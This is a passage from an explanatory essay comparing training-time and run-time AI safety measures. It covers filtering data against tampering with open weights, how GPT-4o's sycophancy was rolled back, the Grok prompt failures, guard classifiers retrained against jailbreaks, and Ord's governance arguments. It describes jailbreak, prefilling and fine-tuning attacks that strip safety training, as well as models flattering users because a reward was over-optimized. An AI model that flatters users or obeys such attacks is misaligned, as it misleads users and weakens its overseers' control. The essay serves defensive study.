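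Filtering is also a small one-off cost. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, roughly $5,800 at $2 an hour. The classifier stage used 0.83 percent of the compute needed to train the model. That share should fall for larger models, because filtering compute depends on the amount of text, while training compute also grows with the number of parameters. At 69 billion parameters and the same data, it would be about 0.08 percent. But only developers that do their own pretraining can add this protection, since a firm that starts from someone else's open model would have to repeat the pretraining.

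The resistance figure comes from about 17 hours of fine-tuning on two GPUs, which would cost around $70 at the same hourly price. That was more fine-tuning than any comparable study had tried, but a well-funded attacker could spend a thousand times as much. The models were also small and had no instruction fine-tuning. The test measured factual knowledge, so it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone through the practical stages of making a weapon.

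Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they performed well on 1,000 questions that came with the relevant scientific abstract. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues note that when a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. They also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to strengthen the protection, but found no convincing benefit.

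Filtering doesn't suit every kind of bad behaviour. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues suggests that it works better against complex harms such as help with weapons than against simple ones such as offensive text. Some dangerous abilities are also inseparable from useful ones. A model that writes good code can be misused for cyberattacks, and few developers would filter out programming to prevent that. Filtering doesn't make answers more honest or helpful either, so it doesn't replace the gains from best-of-n or RLHF.

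### Is a filtered model really harder to retrain?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute what the Deep Ignorance result shows. Their argument begins with a distinction between what a model knows and how fast it can learn. Suppose a tiny model outputs

a · x

where *x* is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is always equal to *x*. At *a* = 0 the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. With the error measured as ½(a − 1)², a single training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is right every time. The model began in complete ignorance and was one step from perfect. The input already held everything it needed. In the same way, a language model that has never read about dangerous viruses may still have learned enough general biology to pick the subject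 up quickly.

The speed of learning also depends on which set of weights training starts from. Many different sets give exactly the same answers to every prompt, but training changes some of them faster than others. Rosati and colleagues call a switch from one such set to another a reparameterization, which requires no extra training or data. They applied it to the released Deep Ignorance models and then fine-tuned each version for 293 updates, with three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy on the training questions and on held-out questions, along with the median number of updates needed to reach 60 percent on the training questions.

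| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Unfiltered, reparameterized to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, reparameterized to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The unfiltered model, which was trained on all the dangerous material, could thus be made to look more resistant to relearning than the filtered one, so slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is missing. The reverse change is a bigger problem for anyone relying on filtering, because it brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions.

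Rosati and colleagues' challenge is narrower than some of their wording suggests. They say at one point that the resistance figures are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written, but later limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, and describe their result as a limit on certifying resistance, not on the usefulness of filtering. The later description fits the evidence better. On held-out questions, the fastest filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by six points, and three seeds are too few to show whether that gap is real or due to chance. The runs were also short, at 293 updates compared with 10,000 steps in the original study.

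Slowing the unfiltered model shows that a test can mislead, but an attacker would want the version that learns fastest. The relevant comparison for a release is between the fastest-learning versions of the filtered and unfiltered models over a long training run. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer can reasonably treat filtering as an inexpensive obstacle of unknown strength.

### Which protections are ready

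Tse and colleagues assess how mature each defence is. Their framework comes jointly from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in showing that release can be managed.

| Protection | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | among the most durable defences available, but incomplete |
| Fine-tuning meant to resist tampering | promising, not yet robust |
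| Training dangerous abilities into a separate module and withholding it | shown only at small scale |
| Guard models released with the weights | trivial to disable, still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse |
| Encrypted weights and hardware keys | not demonstrated at frontier scale |
| Watermarks that trace copies of the weights | removable with some effort, helpful for finding the source afterwards |

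The dispute over the Deep Ignorance study somewhat weakens the case for filtering, which relies partly on that study. Tse and colleagues also say that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities, which makes it hard to decide what to filter. The rest of the list offers little that a developer could rely on today against a capable attacker.

Because no safeguard is dependable, the developer has to ask how dangerous the model would be without any. OpenAI did a version of this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, when it fine-tuned them adversarially and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such a test can justify releasing a model whose safeguards will fail, as long as the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in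 larger models, so a result for one size may not hold for the next.

Developers can also delay releasing the weights, which is irreversible. For GLM-5.3, released in 2026, Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system, in which developers share more as they show that the model is safe. During the early stages, a classifier protects the model as well as it would protect a closed one, and the developer can see what people try to do with it.

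### What the money buys after release

Run-time safety gives no protection against someone who deliberately misuses released weights, however much the developer spends on it. The share of traffic it covers is a misleading measure of protection, because even if hosts with classifiers handled 99 percent of queries to an open model, misusers could and would still use the model without one.

The same classifier can be worth its cost for the other 99 percent of users. Most people who ask a hosted model for medical advice or help with homework don't want to remove its safeguards, and a filter can catch harmful answers they didn't seek. If a developer publishes a guard model with the weights, hosts don't have to pay to train their own, but they still have to pay to run it, and some won't.

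Releasing the weights strengthens the case for training to improve ordinary answer quality, because every copy benefits from one training run. If 200 firms each answer 1,000 queries a day with the same released model, they together pass the small firm's break-even volume of about 36,000 queries in under five hours. A developer that uses best-of-n in-house can distil it into the weights before release.

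Spending before release protects best against the worst misuse. Filtering the training data for a few thousand dollars is probably worthwhile even if it slows attackers only a little. A serious attempt to tamper with the model before release costs far less than learning after publication that it can be made dangerous. If the tampered model is too dangerous to circulate, refusal training and run-time screening cannot make the weights safe to publish, but the developer can still offer the model through its own servers, where a classifier works.

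## Fixing bad behaviour by run-time changes or retraining

Nobody can patch weights that other people have already downloaded, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change its behaviour after launch. How fast it can do so matters, because users keep getting faulty answers until the repair takes effect:

faulty answers = fault rate × queries per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

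Suppose one answer in 1,000 is faulty, the service handles a million queries a day, and the developer notices the problem after two days. If the repair waits ten weeks for the next training update, users get 72,000 faulty answers. A prompt edit on the second day that prevents 80 percent of later faults cuts the total to 16,000. Going back to an older model without the fault, one day after noticing, cuts it to 3,000.

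### The repairs, from fastest to slowest

| Repair | Time to take effect | Main cost | Tests needed | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | minutes to hours | staff time, and more text to process on every query | the faulty conversations, ordinary ones and unrelated sensitive topics | odd answers in conversations the edit was not meant for |
| Change a threshold or reward weight | minutes to hours | rescoring logged answers | misses and refusals on recent traffic | fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |
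| Update a classifier | about a day | around $100 of GPU time for a small one, plus staff time | the new attack, all earlier ones and harmless queries | more refusals |
| Roll back to an older model | about a day for a very large service | keeping the old version ready to run | whether it still works with current software and prompts | loss of the newer version's improvements |
| Fine-tune the model | days to weeks | hundreds of dollars of GPU time for a small model, plus staff time | behaviour, general ability and refusals | other skills or refusals get worse |
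| Retrain the model | months | much of the original post-training bill, failed runs included | all of the above, plus extended testing by people | new faults |

Fine-tuning here means a short extra run on examples of the fault, and retraining means repeating the whole of post-training or starting from a new base model. The times for these two are rough estimates. Computation is only a small part of the wait, since the small firm's RLHF run in the break-even example would take about ten hours on 16 GPUs. Collecting examples, trying several recipes and testing the result take longer. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks.

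Prompt edits work best when the model lacks a piece of information. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Anthropic changed the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024 to stop the model from describing events after its training cutoff as unverified or as rumours. The model could already follow such an instruction and only needed to receive it. Correcting something a model has learned is harder. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that removing a false claim that a model keeps repeating would be "pretty time-consuming and technically difficult".

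### GPT-4o in April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company used two of these repairs, a prompt edit and a rollback, on one fault. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night, which it says reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

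The rollback ended about four days after the faulty version had reached everyone, and OpenAI took about half of that time to notice the problem. Its pre-launch checks had missed it. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

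OpenAI's early view was that several changes had together caused the fault by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The fault was a form of over-optimization. If OpenAI had used the ratings in a best-of-n score instead, it could have dropped them without retraining.

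The system prompt may also have contributed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an OpenAI employee who said the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". That message told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI edited the prompt but still replaced the model, which suggests that the prompt was not the only cause.

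The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements, including its use of memory and fresher data. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training techniques and its system prompts. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release. These tests slow future updates, but the delay is reasonable for a service that then had 500 million weekly users.

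### Grok in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the opposite experience with system prompts. Its chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X, and several of its failures in 2025 began with a change to its instructions.

In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, told users that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that he wished the employee had asked for confirmation first (VentureBeat).

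The same weakness caused a worse failure on May 14, when someone changed the prompt so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to add checks on prompt changes, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its prompts.

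In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 restored discarded instructions. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers looked for the cause by testing versions of the instructions with different lines removed. The offending lines look like ordinary style requests, so a reviewer would probably have approved them. Testing the updated instructions on a few hundred hostile posts would have been a better check.

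xAI's repairs were quick too, but they needed repairs of their own. A few days later the company found that Grok 4, its newest model, searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up a joke about the July episode. It also looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion. xAI added instructions against both, and Willison noted that it later extended one of them with the words "even when asked". Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political leanings through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) quoted him. He expected the next base model to be better.

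Publishing the prompts helped outsiders less than it could have, because the published history was missing a line that xAI had blamed for the July failure. Willison, who found the omission, recommended that the public copy update automatically.

A prompt edit also affects only the product that uses the prompt. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested Grok 4 with a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web version, scores for endorsing the idea ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025 and from 70 to 75 two weeks later. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. The paper plausibly attributes the shift to an unannounced configuration change, although xAI published no explanation. A company that tests a model through the API could easily miss a fault like this, and a prompt repair on the website would not help its customers.

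### Teaching a guard from a few examples

When the fault is a new way of getting past the safeguards, the developer can update the classifier that guards the model and leave the model alone. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this works with very few examples. They guarded three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight ones, with Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that screens prompts. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they gave the defence between one and 25 successful attacks. A language model then wrote 1,000 more attempts in the same style, and the defence learned from those. They compared five defences:

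| Defence | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the guard | the guard's weights | largest drop in successful attacks, smallest rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | a list of patterns, written by a language model, that block matching prompts | more than a 15-fold drop after one example, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding classifier | a simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of the prompt | much weaker on variants |
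| Examples in the guard's prompt | the five most similar known attacks, shown to the guard | held up better on variants than the two above |
| Written reminder | a sentence added to the user's prompt | sometimes better on variants, little gain from more generated examples |

With one example of each kind of attack, fine-tuning the guard cut successful attacks by 99.6 percent on new attempts of the same kinds and by 93.6 percent on altered versions it had not seen. Much of this reduction came from the generated examples. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12 percent when the guard trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3 percent when it trained on the full 1,000, including the generated ones.

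All five defences raised refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user queries, by amounts that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. For the fine-tuned guard, they set the blocking threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their original rate. Those data also included WildChat queries, and they acknowledge that the good result may be partly due to the guard being fitted to that source. A company with different traffic can expect more refusals until it trains the guard on its own queries.

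The altered attacks all belonged to the same six kinds, so the 15-fold figure does not apply to unobserved kinds of attack. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can spot a successful attack afterwards. They warn that quick repair alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause serious harm.

### How often a detector needs retraining

An unchanged guard can also become less effective as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. A 3-billion-parameter detector, trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged, missed 0.2 percent of attacks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later.

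They then retrained the detector at regular intervals, using either human labels or the detector's own earlier verdicts. The table shows the share of attacks caught. The first column covers the last month of data, with 0.1 percent of harmless prompts flagged, and the other two cover the whole period, with 0.3 percent flagged.

| Retraining | Started with a month of human labels, then its own | Started with a week of human labels, then its own | Started with a week, human labels throughout |
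|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Monthly | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Weekly | 99.7% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining when the detector started with enough human labels. Over the whole period, weekly retraining cut the share of missed attacks from 4.2 to 0.3 percent, with no human labels after the first month. A detector that started with only one week of human labels improved much less when retrained on its own labels, probably because it trained on its own mistakes. When Piet and colleagues allowed 1 percent of harmless prompts to be flagged, this detector did slightly worse with retraining than without it.

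The dataset makes self-labelling look easier than it may be in practice. About 3,000 of the attacks come from only 76 templates, which the team sampled by popularity on a website, so each week's attacks closely resemble the previous week's. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. The retrained detector was weak on two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from the data, catching only 10 percent of the successful attacks of one kind and 14 percent of the other.

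A separate monitor caught 51 and 79 percent of the same attacks. When an answer looks harmful, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten other known harmful requests and checks whether a small model answers them too. The monitor flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could add the new attack to the detector's training data.

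### A guard that updates itself

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has run such a loop in a commercial product since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe six rounds of updates to its 1.7-billion-parameter guard. Three dealt with new kinds of jailbreak and three with kinds of harmful content that the guard had not covered, such as help with gambling. A round goes as follows:

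1. The security team confirms a failure and supplies at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, which takes about five hours.
3. The system checks them and keeps mainly those that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, which takes about three hours.
4. It trains a new guard from the original base model on everything kept so far, which takes about six hours on eight H100 GPUs.

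The total is 16 hours. The training in step 4 takes 48 GPU-hours, which costs about $100 at $2 per GPU-hour. Two of the six rounds needed a further reinforcement-learning stage, which added about eight hours.

Sangfor's staff had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues say the new system needs roughly a fifth of the time, but their reported ranges allow anything from a fifth to three fifths. The measured time also excludes the period before anyone noticed the threat and the review before release. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, or seven a month, compared with three or four when staff did the work. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the examples are weak in that language, and then handed the case to staff.

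The tests before release use F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the guard misses harmful text or blocks harmless text. A new guard must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. This rule would let a guard lose four points in every round, but that did not happen. On the first threat, the score was 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth. Scores on five of six general safety tests rose slightly, and the sixth fell by a quarter of a point. Because every round starts from the base model, the team can discard a bad update without keeping any of its effects.

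Retraining also let the guard catch more harmful prompts while blocking fewer harmless ones, which moving a threshold cannot do. On requests for help with gambling, the original guard caught 43 percent of harmful prompts and blocked 18 percent of harmless ones, while the retrained guard caught 99 percent and blocked 1.5 percent. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, so it is only a stopgap for the hours before a new classifier is ready.

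Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to feed the system misleading examples. The tests mostly used the company's own traffic, although the guard also scored 92 to 97 on three sets of attacks reproduced from published research. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the results do not extend to long conversations.

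### When training should follow the patch

Run-time fixes accumulate in the system prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) traced 12 published versions of Claude Sonnet's system prompt and found that each step added a net 362 words on average, or about 4,000 words (roughly 5,300 tokens) over the series. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, processing the extra text would cost about a cent per query, three times the price of the short answer in the earlier API example. With the discount for stored input, it would cost a tenth of a cent. Not all of the added text is meant to fix bad behaviour, and Anthropic also deletes material, but every instruction that stays has to work alongside all the others. A prompt with 20 rules has 190 pairs that might conflict, and a 21st rule adds 20 more.

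Patches also go out of date. A prompt may refer to products, dates or people that change, and instructions written to correct one model may affect its successor differently. Developers can retest every instruction when the model changes and delete those that no longer have an effect.

Rising refusals are another reason to move on to training. The safety reminder described in the discussion of reasoning increased over-refusal in all four models that Ri and colleagues tested, and a tighter threshold has the same effect. If a week of patches has stopped the harmful answers but doubled the refusals of harmless requests, the developer has replaced one fault with another. Training can also increase over-refusal, as the mixed results of RAPO showed, so developers need to count refusals after either repair.

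A patch may also leave the underlying tendency in place, so the fault can return in a long conversation, in another language or through an API where the customer writes the system prompt. A developer can check by running the model without the patch. If the fault comes back at its old rate and the product will stay in use, the developer should add the examples collected for the patch to the next training run. If the fault was only a missing fact, as with Claude's cutoff date, the developer can keep the patch.

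*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a fix that falls between run-time changes and retraining. It trains a short prefix, a block of learned numbers placed before the user's text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prefix adds 0.003 percent more parameters, or about 240,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model. It reduced toxic, biased and harmful answers somewhat less than LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, but it is about 200 times smaller, and a developer can combine several prefixes. The method must learn from a safer reference model, so it cannot add behaviour that no available model has. The paper presents it as a way to fix models between major releases.

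Developers should wait to retrain until they know the cause, because a rushed training run can introduce a new fault, as OpenAI's update did. Meanwhile, a patch or a rollback limits the damage. Developers should test the retrained model without the patch, which could otherwise hide a failed training run.

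## Arguments over relying more on inference compute

Most developers already use both training-time and inference-time alignment, so the dispute is over which should get additional safety spending. OpenAI researchers wrote the main paper in favour of run-time compute in January 2025, but the company's launch document for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives training the leading role.

### The case for more run-time compute

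Zaremba and colleagues start from a weakness of adversarial training, which looks for the weights that minimize

average over examples of [ the worst loss over every alteration in *T* ]

where *T* is the set of changes an attacker might make to an input without changing its right answer. Because nobody can list future attacks, developers train against the ones they know and attackers find others, a cycle the team compares to "whack-a-mole". Raising the reasoning effort needs no such list.

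They also argue that inference compute improves robustness to attacks in a way that pretraining compute has not. Models have grown enormously without becoming much harder to attack, and one study they cite found that models with more pretraining compute did worse on jailbreak tests.

Developers can also use more run-time compute when the stakes are higher. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using "higher levels of compute for reasoning on safety" when a mistake would be serious. Toby Ord makes a similar point about capability in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), explaining that a developer can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question, whereas a tenfold larger model costs more on every query. Extra compute for a small share of queries adds little to the total bill, as the break-even calculations showed.

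Using more inference compute on high-stakes queries works only if the developer can identify them. A system that sets effort by difficulty may use very little compute on dangerous questions, because they are often easy to answer. Attackers would also look for phrasings that make their requests appear routine.

Some of the compute may add no cost because customers already pay for it for other reasons. If a customer pays for thousands of reasoning tokens to get better code, any added resistance to planted instructions is free. This argument covers only longer reasoning on tasks that need it. It doesn't apply to best-of-16, where the 15 extra answers would be bought only for alignment.

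Advocates of run-time methods other than longer reasoning point to how easily attackers have defeated safety training. Qiu and colleagues cite researchers who compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and others whose prefilling attacks always succeeded against Claude 3 and 3.5. These models are old, but the first case is still relevant because a vendor that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can keep screening the model's answers even if fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Qiu and colleagues conclude that developers need protection "beyond training-phase safety alignment", which supports adding run-time methods to training rather than replacing it.

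Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that their own work might be "safetywashing", or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They reply that more capable models have tended to do worse on tests similar to theirs. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model that reasons better would probably do better anyway on their arithmetic tasks with planted passages.

### The case for training first

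OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes model alignment as "the primary lever to prevent potential misaligned behavior" and monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". OpenAI now monitors all tool-using inference in the public deployment of GPT-6 Astra, at "significant compute cost".

OpenAI says it improved alignment at several stages of training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that, on difficult requests, Astra gave safer answers and refused fewer harmless requests. These results come from the company's own tests, and they can't show how much alignment training contributed because the two models differ in many other ways.

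One of the new protections combines training-time and inference-time methods. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk. The model receives the flag at run time, but the stricter behaviour is in the weights, so it doesn't need to generate extra answers or reason for longer. This partly answers the argument about stakes, since a trained model can also be more careful with some queries than with others.

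The older argument for training is that it costs less at high volume. Ord compares the traditional business of language models to software, which has a large upfront cost and a small cost for each additional customer. Training a model to refuse follows the same pattern. Inference compute also takes up chips that could serve other people. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

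Training also protects users more equally. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the versions of its models that used the most inference compute. If safety depends on reasoning effort and effort depends on price, people on the cheapest plan get the weakest protection. Attackers could also choose the lowest effort setting if customers are allowed to change it. A developer could set a minimum effort for everyone, but it would then pay for the extra reasoning on every query.

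Finally, trained behaviour still protects people who run a downloaded model unchanged, though it is weak against deliberate removal.

### The case for treating them as complements

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give some support to a third view, that the best training depends on how much compute the model will get at run time. Standard advice for pretraining, known as the Chinchilla rule, is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. It assumes that the model gets one try at each question. Roberts and colleagues asked what changes if it gets *k* tries. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the two budgets are

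training compute = 6 · *N* · *D*

run-time compute per token = 2 · *N* · *k*

With fixed training and inference budgets, a smaller model can be trained for longer and sampled more times. In one test, the inference budget allowed one sample from a 901-million-parameter model or 27 from a 37-million-parameter one. The same training budget covered about 5 billion tokens for the larger model and about 115 billion for the smaller one. On simple reasoning questions, the small model produced at least one right answer 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent for the large one, which was the best choice under the conventional approach. Small models with long training did better on all eight tasks, and on all three that were retested after fine-tuning.

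The result concerns capability, and several things limit what it says about alignment:

- It counts a question as solved if any of the samples is right. A chat service has to return one answer, so a reward model has to find the good one, and earlier experiments showed how often a verifier misses it.
- The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks tested knowledge, language and reasoning. None measured preferences or safety.
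- The budgets cover pretraining and sampling. They leave out alignment training, whose share is the very thing a developer would want to know.
- Models with very long pretraining are harder to fine-tune, and the recommended amount of pretraining fell somewhat after fine-tuning. Alignment training is a kind of fine-tuning, so the same recipe could make a model harder to align.

The study therefore supports planning both stages together, but it gives no ratio for alignment.

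Ord has suggested a ratio for capability. If each doubling of a kind of compute adds a fixed amount, then

gain = a · log(pretraining) + b · log(reinforcement learning) + c · log(inference)

and the best split gives each kind a share proportional to its coefficient, because at that point an extra dollar buys the same gain anywhere. In the online discussion Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord gives 3:1:2 as a possible example, which would put half the compute into pretraining, a sixth into reinforcement learning and a third into inference. No share falls to zero under this formula, however poor the returns. Ord adds that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree inference scaling, helps mainly where a program can verify the answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness are mostly not like that.

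Researchers disagree about how much each approach returns. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. He bases this on charts in which each tenfold increase in compute raised the score about half as much for training as for inference, so the same gain takes 100 squared times more training compute. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the charts have few data points. It also cites a study in which one training algorithm improved more than twice as fast as another, and a difference of that size would cut Ord's 10,000 to about 100. Epoch also notes that inference might do better than Ord thinks, because his estimate mostly leaves out best-of-n.

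Compute spent running a model can also be used to train it. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind that repeatedly used search to play better than its network could alone, then trained the network to imitate that play. After 40 days, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, which is professional level. With search it had a rating of 5,185, far above any human player, so search still added skill after this distillation had moved a great deal of it into the weights. Alignment, however, has no measure of success as reliable as winning a game of Go.

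### Ord's governance argument and the replies

Ord is mainly interested in how inference scaling affects regulation. He argues that if performance comes increasingly from compute at run time, it matters less who has the weights and more who can get inference compute. A stolen or downloaded model is worth less to a business that still has to pay for all that inference. Ord has softened his claim about open-weight models. The February version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said that rapid scaling would lower their importance, and the October version says it would "somewhat" lower it.

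He also makes an exception for someone who wants only a few answers, such as information about a chemical weapon, since that person can afford to spend heavily on each one. Inference scaling therefore makes more models good enough for such a person, even as it makes stolen weights less attractive to a business. Run-time safeguards can't stop someone who already has the weights.

Ord is concerned that many AI regulations apply only above a certain amount of training compute, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. Regulators who looked only at training would miss it. He wants evaluators to test models with large inference budgets, but he doesn't propose abandoning the thresholds.

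In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that benchmark scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. He did this work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed international agreement relies on training thresholds, though he writes in his own name.

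He estimates that saving a factor of 10 in training compute takes about 25 times more inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. His own example gives a lower figure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300, which is 14 times more. At these rates, making up a factor of 1,000 in training would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times more inference, a range that includes Ord's 10,000. The two therefore roughly agree on how much inference is needed to make up for less training. They differ on whether a small model can keep improving for that long before it plateaus, though Ord accepts that plateaus exist. Ruiloba Portilla found that the useful number of tokens has generally grown over time, so the answer could change.

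For alignment, a plateau would limit how much run-time compute can make up for poor training. The image experiments described earlier also suggest such a limit, since reasoning helped adversarially trained models most.

### Where the sides part

**Adaptive attackers.** Zaremba and colleagues say it is "still open" whether attack success always tends to zero as reasoning increases. They compare safety rules to laws and the model to a judge. More time to think helps a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't close a loophole. The developer also pays for extra reasoning on every query that uses it, while attackers pay only for their own attempts. Training has a similar problem. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and those tests can't show how it will handle new kinds.

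A direct test would give skilled attackers months to work on three versions of one model, one at low reasoning effort, one at high reasoning effort and one with targeted adversarial training, and would measure the cost of each defence. If high effort still protected the model after the attackers had adapted to it, the case for relying on training would be weaker. If the attackers' success rate returned to its low-effort level, advocates of reasoning would lose their best argument, which is that it works without knowing the attacks in advance.

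Epoch AI responds to Ord's concerns about cost by pointing to falling prices. At the fastest rate it considers, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. But falling prices don't change the relative costs of the methods, so a competitor who skips best-of-16 would still pay less. Epoch's figures also track the cost of reaching a given level of capability. A more useful measure for this debate would be the cost of keeping attack success below, say, 1 percent against current attackers. If that cost fell similarly fast, it would strongly favour inference-time alignment, while a flat or rising cost would favour training.

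**Who controls deployment.** Cheap inference makes run-time safeguards less expensive, but it also makes it harder to ensure that they are used. If a small distilled model can soon match today's best on an ordinary computer, more people will run models where no developer can add a classifier. If the strongest models instead keep needing so much compute that only a few companies can host them, run-time safeguards could cover most dangerous uses. Ord doubts that even this would make control easy, because inference can spread across many data centres, which makes customer checks and monitoring less effective. The number of independent hosts for frontier-level models would therefore be good evidence on this point. A trained safeguard that survived determined fine-tuning would also be good evidence, because it would give training-time alignment an advantage that it now has only against casual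 users.

Over-optimization affects both inference-time and training-time alignment, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer either. Longer reasoning relies on the model instead of a reward model, so it helps only if the model is trying to follow its rules. OpenAI's September document reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Ri and colleagues found that the written reasoning of small models rarely decides the answer when safety is at stake, so evidence that it does decide the answer would strengthen the case for longer reasoning. One test of the training side would be to give unfamiliar tasks to two versions of one model that differ only in their alignment training, while a monitor records their behaviour without intervening. If the better-trained version behaved well on these tasks too, OpenAI would have firmer grounds for calling alignment its primary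 lever.
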